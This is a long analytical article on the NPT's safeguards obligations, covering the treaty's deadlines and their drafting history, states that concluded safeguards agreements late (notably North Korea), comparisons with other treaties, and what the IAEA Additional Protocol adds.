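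Syria could have refused, but a refusal makes it harder for a state to keep stalling because it gives the Board a specific failure to act on. After North Korea turned inspectors away in 1993, the Board found it in non-compliance and the case went to the Security Council. When Heinonen wrote 17 years later, the case was still open and North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons.

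## The deadline: 180 days to start talks, 18 months to finish

Article III.4 of the NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, individually or together with other states, and sets the timetable. The original parties had to begin negotiations within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force. A state that joins after those 180 days must begin negotiations no later than the day it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. In both cases, the agreement must be in force within 18 months of the start of negotiations.

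The agreement must be in force, not just signed, within the 18 months. In that time the state and the agency have to settle the text, the Board has to approve it, and the government has to complete whatever its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament. The treaty puts the duty to meet the deadline on the state alone, although the state controls only part of this process.

### Two calendars

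For an original party such as Ireland, the 180 days began on 5 March 1970 and ended on 1 September 1970. A state that opened talks on that last day had until 1 March 1972 to bring its agreement into force. That gave it almost two years in total, but the first year was of little use because the model agreement was not ready until 10 March 1971, six months into the 18.

A government that started talks early also had to finish them earlier. One that opened talks on the day the treaty entered into force would have had to finish by 5 September 1971, so the clause slightly favours states that wait.

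States that joined later had much less time to open talks. According to the list of parties kept by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Uruguay ratified on 31 August 1970, which left it one day to open them. Guatemala ratified three weeks later and had to open talks the day it ratified.

Timor-Leste joined under the later rule on 5 May 2003, less than a year after independence. It had to start negotiating with the IAEA by that date and have an agreement in force by 5 November 2004. The agreement took effect in 2024.

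Read literally, the clause also lets a state avoid the second deadline by never starting negotiations, because the 18 months run from the day they start. The sensible reading is that the 18 months run at the latest from the last day on which the state could lawfully have started, since otherwise a state would gain by missing the first deadline. But the treaty does not say this explicitly. Nor does it define what counts as starting, which could be a letter to the IAEA, a first meeting or an exchange of drafts.

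### The guillotine and how it disappeared

The Americans first wanted a single deadline for everyone. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018) reports that in March 1967 William Foster, the chief American negotiator, responded to a demand for safeguards without delay by saying that the IAEA had only 12 inspectors and might need two or three years to get the system fully working. The draft that the United States showed its allies at the end of that month required safeguards within three years of the treaty's entry into force.

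The last paragraph of that draft, known as the "guillotine", dealt with countries already under another international inspection system, which in practice meant Euratom. If the IAEA and that system did not agree within three years on how the IAEA would verify the system's work, IAEA safeguards would apply anyway. The paragraph did not cover countries negotiating with the IAEA on their own, so it would not have applied to a case like Timor-Leste's even if it had been kept.

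An automatic default changes the bargaining because the side that prefers it can let the talks fail. Euratom's members feared that the three-year deadline would weaken their bargaining position, and West Germany's ambassador said so to NATO on 4 April. But the Americans told the Germans that without a time limit, the talks would reach an impasse and other countries would put off IAEA safeguards until Euratom had its deal.

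West Germany then proposed a text that kept the three-year deadline for the two organisations to reach agreement but left open what would happen if they missed it. The United States found this acceptable, and the other Euratom countries agreed to it shortly after a NATO meeting on 20 April, so the guillotine lasted about a month.

The figures of 180 days and 18 months came later, in the Soviet compromise draft of 1 September 1967. Ambassador Roshchin, the Soviet negotiator, told the Americans that the combined two-year period came from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty signed earlier that year. He said this gave it some international standing and that he would object to lengthening it. The draft may have been partly American. Bunn recalls writing a text that drew on the same Latin American treaty and reworking it with two Soviet colleagues. Neither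 side had authority to change its position, so each reported the result to its own capital as the other's draft.

In the September version, states "may" conclude agreements with the IAEA. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, handed over a revision on 25 September that replaced "may" with "shall".

Allied governments repeatedly checked the new text for a "guillotine", a deadline after which IAEA safeguards would apply automatically, even without an agreement between the IAEA and Euratom. British officials thought the earlier American draft had contained one and the Soviet draft did not. The West Germans cared less about the time limit than about the obligation to introduce IAEA safeguards, which they found in the Soviet draft. According to the U.S. Department of State, Washington told its allies in a note on 5 October that it read the text to mean IAEA safeguards could not apply in the Euratom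 countries until the two organisations had reached an agreement. Later that month, the foreign ministers of Euratom's non-nuclear members still made the absence of a guillotine one of their five conditions.

A change to another paragraph did more to rule out automatic inspections. Under the Soviet draft, each state would accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", a system that already existed. The American counter-proposal of 2 November, adapted from a British suggestion, changed this to safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the agency. Roshchin objected that nobody could tell what kind of safeguards would emerge from the negotiations. A week later he tried and failed to get the words "negotiated and" removed, and both governments put forward the American wording on 18 January 1968. A party without an agreement has therefore promised to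 accept safeguards whose terms have not yet been settled.

### The day after the deadline

The treaty sets no penalty for a missed deadline and assigns no body to declare a breach. Article VIII lets the parties hold a review conference every five years, but only to review how the treaty operates. The treaty mentions the Security Council once, as a recipient of withdrawal notices.

A state that misses the deadline also keeps its right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article IV makes that right conditional on "conformity with Articles I and II", which cover transferring and acquiring weapons, but doesn't mention Article III, which requires safeguards.

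The IAEA's own enforcement procedure is little help when a state has no safeguards agreement. As Carlson and colleagues describe it, the process starts with inspectors' findings, and such a state has no inspectors.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can suspend a treaty towards a state in material breach if they all agree. This remedy is unattractive for the NPT because it would need about 190 governments to agree, and suspension could also weaken the state's promise not to build nuclear weapons.

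The negotiators had thought about sanctions. When Italian scientists asked in March 1967 what would happen to violators, the Americans replied that it depended on the violation. If a country broke the safeguards requirements, other parties might withhold nuclear supplies. If it acquired a weapon, they might leave the treaty. Individual governments would decide whether to take either step, and the treaty text included neither as a penalty.

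### Deadlines in other treaties

Two other nuclear treaties set almost the same deadlines as the NPT. One is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), a complete ban that has been in force since January 2021 and that no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, works differently.

| Treaty | Deadline | What starts the clock | Must a separate agreement come before inspections? |
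|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Talks within 180 days for original parties, or by the day of joining for later ones; agreement in force within 18 months | For talks, the treaty's entry into force or the state's deposit; for the agreement, the start of talks | Yes |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | Talks within 180 days; agreement in force within 18 months | For talks, the state's deposit; for the agreement, the start of talks | Yes |
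| TPNW, for states without nuclear weapons | Talks within 180 days; agreement in force within 18 months | For both, the treaty's entry into force for that state | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations within 30 days | The convention's entry into force for that state | No |

The Treaty of Tlatelolco allows lateness "in case of unforeseen circumstances or force majeure". The NPT's drafters copied its time limits and left out this exception, so the NPT's deadline is stricter. But the Latin American treaty has a General Conference that can take note of a party's failure to comply and, if the violation might endanger peace, report it to the Security Council. Parties' compliance has still been uneven. Mexico ratified in September 1967 and had an agreement with the IAEA within a year, while Colombia ratified in 1972 and had none in force until 1982.

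The TPNW fixes the gap in the NPT's wording. Its 18 months run from the day the treaty binds the state, so delaying the talks does not extend the deadline. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* also sets out the Article 4 rules for states that give up nuclear weapons. These states need an agreement that gives credible assurance that declared material stays in peaceful use and that nothing is undeclared. If a state disarms before joining, the limits are again 180 days and 18 months. If it joins first, it must start talks by the time it has finished disarming, and the treaty does not specify what safeguards apply in the meantime. Article 4 is untested because no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

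The TPNW's record with other states looks good but is hard to interpret. At the end of 2024, only four non-nuclear-armed states had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and none of them had joined the TPNW, but most TPNW members already had agreements when they joined. Timor-Leste is a better test because it had no agreement in force when it ratified the TPNW in June 2022. Ratification gave it a new deadline of March 2024, and its agreement took effect that year, at most nine months late. It had missed the NPT's deadline by almost two decades. The second deadline may have helped, though the IAEA and other governments were also pressing for the agreement.

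Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare its chemical weapons and relevant industrial plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If it has such weapons, it must give inspectors access to them immediately after declaring them. An annex to the convention sets out the inspectors' powers, so a state accepts those powers by joining. Individual plants may still need a facility agreement, but under the annex, the agreement for plants handling certain precursor chemicals comes after the first inspection, normally within 90 days.

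States have missed the 30-day deadline too. The United States declared its chemical weapons on time in 1997 but its industrial plants only in 2000, because Congress was slow to pass the necessary law and the executive branch was slow to issue the regulations. OPCW inspectors could not begin routine visits to American industry until then. The treaty already contained the inspection rules, so no second negotiation was needed, but inspectors still needed the state to declare its sites.

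### Does a date, a ready text or a sanction make the difference?

There is some evidence that deadlines work. Norway's NPT safeguards agreement entered into force on 1 March 1972, the last permitted day for original parties, and those of Iraq, Malaysia and New Zealand did so the day before. These dates are too close together to be a coincidence. The need for reactor fuel can't be the only explanation, since Malaysia had no reactor at the time. But dozens of states shared that deadline, and the IAEA and the other parties were all watching it. Timor-Leste's deadline in November 2004 applied to it alone, and few people outside the agency are likely to have noticed it pass. A shared deadline is probably more effective than the same number of months counted separately for each state.

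Having a model agreement to work from removes one reason for delay. The states that finished on time in 1972 did so with less than a year to use it. Timor-Leste still took two decades, although the model was more than thirty years old when the country joined the NPT. A small government may have less trouble with the wording than with finding the officials and parliamentary time for an agreement about nuclear material the country hardly has.

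None of these four treaties imposes an automatic sanction for missing the date. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest. If a state fails to correct a compliance problem within the time set by the OPCW's Executive Council, the member states can suspend its rights. They did this to Syria in April 2021, after it missed a 90-day limit for declaring weapons and facilities linked to chemical attacks. Syria lost its vote in the organisation but still had not produced a complete declaration when its government fell in December 2024. Pressure from outside the convention had worked faster in 2013, when Syria faced the threat of American air strikes and a Security Council resolution was in place. It let inspectors in on 1 October, two weeks before the convention bound it.

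The sanction therefore seems to matter less than whether inspectors have to wait for a second agreement. A late state under the Chemical Weapons Convention is failing to carry out inspection rules that already bind it, whereas a late state under the NPT does not accept any until it concludes the second agreement. But writing the rules into the treaty takes time. Negotiators in Geneva worked on the chemical weapons text from 1980 to 1992, while the Americans and Soviets still had Article III of the NPT blank ten months before the treaty opened for signature.

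## States that joined the treaty and left the agreement unconcluded

In mid-2018, 48 years after the NPT took effect, twelve of its parties still had no safeguards agreement in force, according to the IAEA (2018). By June 2026 only one was left. Most of the states that were late to bring an agreement into force were small, poor countries without a reactor. North Korea was also late, and it separated plutonium before inspectors had any right to see its reprocessing plant.

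### From 45 states to one

The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) lists the date each agreement took effect. The figures below for 2003 to 2013 are reconstructed from those dates by counting backwards from the twelve. They leave out Bosnia and Herzegovina, which Yugoslavia's old agreement covered until 2013. The method becomes unreliable before 2003, because many more states were still joining the treaty.

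| Date | Parties with no agreement in force | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2003 | about 45 | |
| End of 2008 | about 30 | 16 agreements took effect, including those of Cuba and Niger; Montenegro joined the treaty |
| End of 2013 | 12 | 18 took effect, including those of Saudi Arabia and Kenya |
| End of 2018 | 11 | Djibouti and Liberia; the State of Palestine joined the treaty |
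| End of 2019 | 10 | Benin |
| End of 2021 | 8 | Eritrea and Micronesia |
| End of 2022 | 5 | Cabo Verde, Guinea-Bissau and the State of Palestine |
| End of 2023 | 4 | Sao Tome and Principe |
| End of 2024 | 3 | Timor-Leste |
| June 2026 | 1 | Guinea and Somalia |

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted four states without a safeguards agreement at the end of 2024, while the IAEA counted three. The Monitor covers every country without nuclear weapons, whether or not it has joined the NPT. Its fourth state was South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has never joined, so it hasn't promised to conclude an agreement under the treaty.

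Equatorial Guinea is the last party without an agreement. The Board of Governors approved a text for it on 13 June 1986, six weeks after the country's deadline, but Equatorial Guinea never brought it into force. In the year to June 2025, the Board approved a new text based on newer standard wording. In mid-2026 the IAEA still listed no safeguards agreement for the country, and in October the country's ambassador was still discussing how to join the agency.

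### How late, and why

In the table below, the due date assumes that each state opened talks on the last day the treaty allowed.

| State | Joined the NPT | Agreement due | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 5 March 1970 | 1 March 1972 | 10 April 2026 | 54 years |
| Guinea-Bissau | 20 August 1976 | 20 February 1978 | 23 June 2022 | 44 years |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1 November 1984 | 1 May 1986 | Not in force | 40 years so far |
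| Guinea | 29 April 1985 | 29 October 1986 | 2026 | 39 years |
| Syria | 24 September 1969 | 1 March 1972 | 18 May 1992 | 20 years |
| Timor-Leste | 5 May 2003 | 5 November 2004 | 2024 | about 20 years |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 October 1988 | 3 April 1990 | 13 January 2009 | 19 years |
| North Korea | 12 December 1985 | 12 June 1987 | 10 April 1992 | 5 years |

The most common reason for delay is probably that the state had nothing to inspect, so its government had little reason to hurry. All twelve states on the 2018 list later concluded, or at least negotiated, an agreement with a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures for a state with little or no nuclear material.

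Niger is one exception to this description. It has mined and exported uranium since the 1970s. It joined the NPT in 1992, and its agreement took effect in February 2005, almost eleven years late. An earlier agreement would not have sent inspectors to the mines, but it would have required Niger to report its uranium exports during those years.

War and weak administration help explain some of the longest delays, but they rarely account for the full length. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, leaving no one to conclude an agreement, but the agreement was already 19 years overdue. Once a later government took up the matter, the last steps went quickly. The cabinet approved the agreement on 5 March 2026, 56 years to the day after the NPT entered into force, at a session that also dealt with a military offensive and a drought, according to the Somali National News Agency. Somalia signed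 later that month, and the IAEA records that the agreement took effect on 10 April.

Other governments signed their agreements but took years to complete the domestic steps needed to bring them into force. The Board approved Guinea-Bissau's agreement in March 2012, and both sides had signed it by June 2013. It took effect only in June 2022, when the IAEA received written notice that the country had met its constitutional requirements. Timor-Leste signed in October 2009 and Guinea in December 2011, and each took about 15 more years to bring its agreement into force. Domestic procedure explains only part of these delays, since Guinea-Bissau was already 34 years late when the Board approved its text.

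The reasons for Saudi Arabia's delay are less clear. Its agreement entered into force in 2009 but brought little inspection at first, because it also came with a small quantities protocol, which the kingdom gave up only in the year to June 2025.

North Korea is the clearest case of a government that delayed on purpose.

### North Korea, 1985–92

North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974, and in 1977 it accepted safeguards on a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small test assembly. Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010) write that the Soviet Union wanted the reactor under safeguards. The Soviets also urged North Korea to join the NPT, and apparently would supply two power reactors only if it did. North Korea joined in December 1985, but the power reactors never arrived. The reported condition was that it join the treaty, not that it conclude the safeguards agreement the treaty required.

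The IAEA then mistakenly sent North Korea the older model text for individual facilities instead of INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on the older text would have confined inspectors to the plants it named. By the time the agency had corrected the error, the June 1987 deadline was close, so it allowed North Korea another 18 months, until December 1988. Nothing in the NPT lets the agency extend the deadline, so this was a courtesy and did not change North Korea's obligations under the treaty.

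North Korea let the later date pass as well. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, describes mounting criticism at IAEA meetings and at the treaty's 1990 review conference, while North Korea tried to set political conditions, above all the removal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea. In June 1990 William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that North Korea was the only party to the treaty with significant nuclear facilities and no safeguards agreement (Hansard, 1990).

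The deadlock broke for reasons that had little to do with the treaty. In September 1991 the United States announced that it would withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons from abroad. In November the Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea Nukes* argued that the new policy undercut any excuse for delay, and noted that North Korea wanted economic help from Japan. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years after the original deadline and more than three after the extended one.

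On 4 May North Korea sent in its initial report, which listed much more than the two small facilities already under safeguards. According to Fischer, it included:

- a working 5-megawatt reactor and a plant that made its fuel
- two much larger reactors under construction, of 50 and 200 megawatts
- a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel.

North Korea had designed the reactors to run on natural uranium and was building them itself, so no foreign supplier could have insisted on inspections. Fischer estimates that the 50-megawatt reactor alone could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

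North Korea also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said this was all it had, and that it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990. The inspectors took samples. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel has spent in the reactor, so a laboratory can check an operator's account against the material. By July 1992, the inspectors had found discrepancies in North Korea's account. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel or match the waste that was supposed to come from the same run. There had been several runs, and the agency could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

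More samples of waste could have narrowed this down. American satellite images showed two structures of a type that usually holds nuclear waste, neither of which was in North Korea's initial report. North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. In September 1992 it allowed officials a brief look at the visible part of one building, which later information suggested had a level below ground. It then refused further access, saying that the site was military, which led to the failed special inspection of 1993. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in such disorder that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. The IAEA (2002) still could not verify the initial report a decade after receiving it.

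The one run that North Korea admitted to took place in 1990, after both deadlines. If the agreement had been in force by the end of 1988, inspectors could have had seals and cameras at the reactor, and an account of its fuel, before that run. North Korea might still have obstructed them, as it did later, but it would have had to do so with inspectors present, and the dispute would have started before the plutonium was separated instead of two years afterwards.

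The agreement also let the agency act much faster. While North Korea was merely late in concluding it, the Board never found the country in non-compliance. Inspectors found inconsistencies within three months of the agreement entering into force. In 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance only 51 days after the Director General requested a special inspection.

### Were the other delays harmless?

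Diplomats tend to treat missing agreements as a matter of paperwork, and for most states that seems right. No other state that was late in concluding its agreement is known to have made material for a weapon during the delay. Waldegrave's 1990 answer supports this view, since dozens of parties had no agreement at the time and only one of them had significant facilities.

Lateness is also a poor guide to which states will cheat. Iraq's agreement took effect a day before the deadline, and Iraq went on to run a secret weapons programme. Syria's agreement took effect 20 years late, but the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 was built long after that.

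When a state is late in concluding its safeguards agreement, the evidence that it has nothing to hide comes from what other governments know and from how implausible a secret program would be (a hidden reactor in Guinea-Bissau, for example), not from inspectors. This is decent evidence for a poor country with no nuclear industry, but much weaker for a closed country with its own uranium.

A count of states also doesn't measure how much harm each delay does. If one state in forty is dangerous, nearly all delays are harmless, but that state's delay can do more harm than all the others combined. North Korea's delay left a gap in the record that inspectors never filled. Other governments could see in 1990 that North Korea was the exception, but they had no better way of dealing with it than with Guinea.

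### What the agency can say about a state with no agreement

The IAEA's annual report contains no finding for a state without a safeguards agreement. In 2023 the agency drew conclusions for 189 states, Nuclear Engineering International reported, but it could draw none for the four treaty parties that had no agreement. The agency had no basis for an opinion on states such as Timor-Leste and Somalia, and was not suggesting that they had hidden anything.

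A document setting out the IAEA's older safeguards rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), states that they bind a state only once an agreement is in force, and only as far as the agreement includes them. Comprehensive safeguards work the same way. The IAEA can look at satellite images of a country without an agreement, read its newspapers and write to its foreign ministry, but no safeguards agreement obliges the country to reply.

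On the plain words of Article III, a state that leaves its agreement unconcluded past the time limit is breaking the treaty. These agreements "shall enter into force" within that limit, with no exception for a state with nothing to inspect. A government can argue that concluding an agreement also depends on the agency, and North Korea had a fair excuse until the agency sent it the right text. But that kind of excuse can justify a delay of months, not decades.

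In practice, hardly anyone calls the failure to conclude an agreement a violation. The IAEA's reports describe these states as having "yet to" bring agreements into force, which makes it sound more like a slow start. The agency has reason to be cautious, since its Board has no agreement to judge the state by. Even in North Korea's case, the Board based its April 1993 finding on the country's refusal of access, not on its five-year delay in concluding an agreement.

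### What brought the late states in

Since 2000 the IAEA has had a plan of action to get states to conclude agreements. The plan began with a resolution of the agency's General Conference, and the IAEA describes three main elements. The Director General steps up efforts to conclude agreements, especially with states that have substantial nuclear activities. The agency and its members supply expertise that small governments may lack. Members and agency staff also coordinate their approaches so that they don't each contact a foreign ministry separately.

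Most of this work is patient and low-level. In the year to June 2025, agency staff visited Sierra Leone, took part in events for Guinea and three other countries, and met diplomats in Geneva, New York and Vienna. Guinea's agreement took effect within the following year, 14 years after Guinea signed it.

The number of missing agreements fell from about 45 to 12 in the ten years after 2003, while the plan was running. It is hard to say how much of this drop the plan caused. Eight agreements took effect in 2009, including those of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain, at a time when the Gulf states were looking into nuclear power. A country that hopes to buy a reactor needs safeguards whether or not the IAEA urges it to conclude an agreement.

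Somalia concluded its safeguards agreement after joining the IAEA. The General Conference accepted it as a member in September 2024, when its minister spoke of using nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, according to Dawan Africa's *Somalia Joins International Atomic Energy Agency*. Membership took effect that November, and the agreement followed 17 months later. The IAEA doesn't require new members to conclude one, but membership brings a government into regular contact with the people who can help it do so and gives it a reason to want their goodwill.

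Guinea-Bissau also had a newer deadline under the nuclear ban treaty (TPNW), which required it to bring a safeguards agreement into force by 15 September 2023, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *States Parties*. The agreement entered into force 15 months before that deadline and 44 years after the NPT's. The TPNW doesn't fully explain the timing, because Guinea-Bissau had already signed the agreement in 2013. But like Timor-Leste, it brought its agreement into force soon after taking on the same obligation a second time.

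Diplomatic appeals have been constant and probably matter least. Equatorial Guinea has received them for most of its four decades in the treaty. Hardly anyone opposes these appeals. Even the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, which objects to safeguards measures that would limit its members' treaty rights, urged all remaining states in 2025 to conclude their agreements, as the European Union does.

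Equatorial Guinea may soon have a more practical reason to complete its safeguards agreement. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the country has signed a memorandum on nuclear power and nuclear medicine with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. The plan also includes training specialists, which requires no safeguards agreement, but supplying fuel and a reactor would require one because Article III.2 forbids Russia to supply them unless the nuclear material is under safeguards.

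## What the Additional Protocol adds

Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement had been in force for 19 years when the 1991 Gulf War ended. Inspectors working under the ceasefire terms then found that Iraq had spent a decade on a secret weapons programme. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that it was worth perhaps $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. One factory, which used magnets to separate uranium isotopes, had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb.

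Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, write that Iraq did some of this work in buildings adjacent to ones the IAEA was inspecting. According to a first-hand account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, heavily escorted inspectors at the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre saw only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to protect against air attack, hid the rest.

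The inspectors had no right to look behind the banks, because routine inspections covered only the agreed strategic points. Under the agreement, the IAEA also learned little about preparations for enriching uranium. A state must make and test centrifuge rotors long before it puts any uranium in them, but it did not have to report that work. Iraq imported much of its specialised equipment, but the only international transfers that states had to report were those of nuclear material.

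### What the IAEA could already do

The IAEA could fix some of these problems under its existing agreements. In 1992 its Board asked states for design information on new plants much earlier, under the modified Code 3.1. In 1993 its staff began a two-year review, "Programme 93+2", which divided the other proposals into those that existing comprehensive agreements allowed and those that needed each state's consent.

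According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA's existing authority covered measures such as commercial satellite images, remote monitoring, published information and environmental sampling at declared facilities. In 1995 the Board accepted such sampling anywhere inspectors already had access. The IAEA needed new authority for measures such as visits to more places at short notice and visas that let inspectors come and go.

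This division follows from the wording of the comprehensive agreement. The IAEA's general duty to cover all nuclear material is a good reason to let it read newspapers and buy satellite images, but that duty could not by itself override the detailed limits on where routine inspectors may go.

Several governments were uneasy about going further. Germany worried that the IAEA would look like an "international police force", and India feared "police on the prowl". Spain rejected any reform that would require a large budget increase. When the Director General suggested borrowing from the new Chemical Weapons Convention, developing countries generally opposed this. Algeria said the convention differed too much from nuclear safeguards, and India said the convention was still very new.

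A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it that May. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the agreement to American leadership and the nuclear-weapon states' willingness to accept some of the measures themselves. Iraq's lack of influence over the talks after its defeat in war also helped.

An additional protocol takes effect only if a state agrees to it, and governments dispute whether the NPT requires them to agree. If a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement concludes a protocol, it must accept every measure in the model protocol, whereas nuclear-weapon states can choose which measures to accept.

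### What the state must declare

Article 2 of the model text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, extends a state's reporting from nuclear material to the activities around it. Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, the state must describe:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the work uses no nuclear material
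- each building on every nuclear site, with a map and an account of the building's use
- places that make listed equipment, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and the scale of their operations
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants, with their capacity and output
- places holding more than ten tonnes of uranium that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards
- its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

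The state updates this information by 15 May each year. It also reports exports of listed nuclear equipment within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

The IAEA can compare these reports. Suppose one country reports exporting centrifuge parts to another that has declared no enrichment work. The IAEA can ask the importer to confirm the delivery, and the importer has 60 days to answer. Without the protocol, neither country would have had to report the parts.

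The declaration still has gaps. A government need only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the agency about private research that the state neither funds nor controls. Even that duty applies only to work on enrichment, reprocessing or certain radioactive wastes. Basic scientific research is exempt. Mines have to report their output, but they don't have to keep accounts as detailed as a fuel factory's.

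Negotiators also left out "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and other industrial uses. The United States had argued for covering them, since secret programmes could most easily develop around such technologies. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports, but the final text requires routine reports only of exports. Rosenthal and colleagues present these omissions as concessions made to reach agreement. They matter because a state designing a bomb needs explosives and electronics as well as uranium, and neither of the protocol's equipment lists covers explosives or electronics.

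### Where inspectors may go

The protocol calls its visits "complementary access", because they add to ordinary inspections. The rules depend on the place.

| Place | Reason for the visit | Minimum notice | If the state says it cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | To check that nothing is undeclared | 24 hours, or 2 hours during an inspection or design check there | No alternative |
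| Declared mines, ore plants and stocks outside full safeguards | To check that nothing is undeclared | 24 hours | No alternative |
| Declared research and manufacturing locations elsewhere | To settle a question or inconsistency | 24 hours | It must try to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Any other location the agency specifies | To settle a question or inconsistency, by environmental sampling | 24 hours | It must try to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means |

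The two-hour rule deals most directly with the problem at Tuwaitha. An inspector who is already checking a reactor can ask to see the building next door the same morning, and two hours leaves little time to move heavy equipment out. In exceptional circumstances the notice can be shorter.

Environmental sampling works because handling nuclear material usually leaves traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water or vegetation, and laboratories look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The isotopes in a particle can show whether someone enriched the uranium. Uranium-236 forms mainly in reactors, so finding it suggests that some of the material has been through one. The IAEA has the samples analysed in a network of 26 qualified laboratories, including its own.

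A state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons. For instance, a company might cover a machine's control panel while inspectors take samples from the floor around it. The arrangements must still let the agency do what it needs to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

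Short notice would be of little use if an inspector had to wait weeks for a visa, so the state must issue visas that allow repeated entry for at least a year, and must do so within a month of a request. The protocol also lets the agency treat a proposed inspector as accepted if the government does not reject them within three months.

### Why it is not a right to search at will

The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that the IAEA can seek access, with 24 hours' notice, to "[a]ny location specified by the Agency". But Article 4 forbids it from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Outside nuclear sites and the declared mines and stocks, it can seek access only to resolve a question. It must give its reasons in writing and normally let the state explain before asking for access.

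Inspectors may at first take only environmental samples at a location the state has not declared. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results don't settle the question. The state can also say it cannot let them in and offer somewhere nearby instead. Sampling across a wide area, which might help find a plant whose location inspectors don't know, needs the Board's approval.

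The protocol gives inspectors no general right to interview scientists or read purchasing records. In September 2005, when Iran was applying the protocol, the IAEA told its Board that it needed more than the protocol required, including access to individuals, procurement documents and dual-use equipment.

### From "declared" to "all"

For a state with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, the IAEA normally concludes at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities that year. If the state has both, the IAEA may reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

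To reach the broader conclusion, a group of IAEA staff compares the state's declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, trade data and published sources. They look for signs that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. The agency can draw the conclusion only if they find neither. The conclusion is a judgement about the whole country, and the published version gives no probability that a hidden plant exists. How much confidence it deserves depends on how thoroughly the agency looked and how much it was able to observe.

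According to the EEAS, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and had not finished evaluating 63 others that had both instruments in force. For 2024, the IAEA also reported 75, with 61 evaluations unfinished. One of the 75 was Morocco, which received the conclusion for the first time although its protocol had been in force since April 2011.

A state without the broader conclusion is not necessarily under suspicion. In 2025 the IAEA was again unable to draw the conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside the government's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material, but it found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. The count of unfinished evaluations also does not show how many of the states involved have unanswered questions and how many are only waiting for the agency to finish its work.

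### Fewer inspections in return

Governments hoped the new measures would let the IAEA cut back on some of the old ones. In 1993 the agency's advisory group on safeguards recommended studying whether the IAEA could make fewer visits to check spent fuel if it became better at detecting secret reprocessing plants.

The three-month goal for detecting the diversion of plutonium in spent fuel assumes that the state may have a hidden plant ready to separate it. If the IAEA has good reason to believe that no such plant exists, a state that took the fuel would have to build one first, so inspectors would have longer to notice the loss and could visit less often. Combining the two instruments in this way is called "integrated safeguards", and the IAEA can use it once it has drawn the broader conclusion.

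The agency now plans inspections through a "state-level approach" for each country. Its staff first estimate how long each route to weapons material would take, using standard processing times for a model secret plant. They then set a goal for covering each route and a target for detecting each step, and choose which measures to use, and how often, to meet those targets. Complementary access is particularly useful for detecting steps that would take place at undeclared sites.

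By mid-2025 the IAEA had used its latest version of this method for 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. The expected number of field visits and other checks stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, and rose slightly for a few. This result compares the revised method with earlier plans, so it does not measure how much accepting the protocol reduces inspections.

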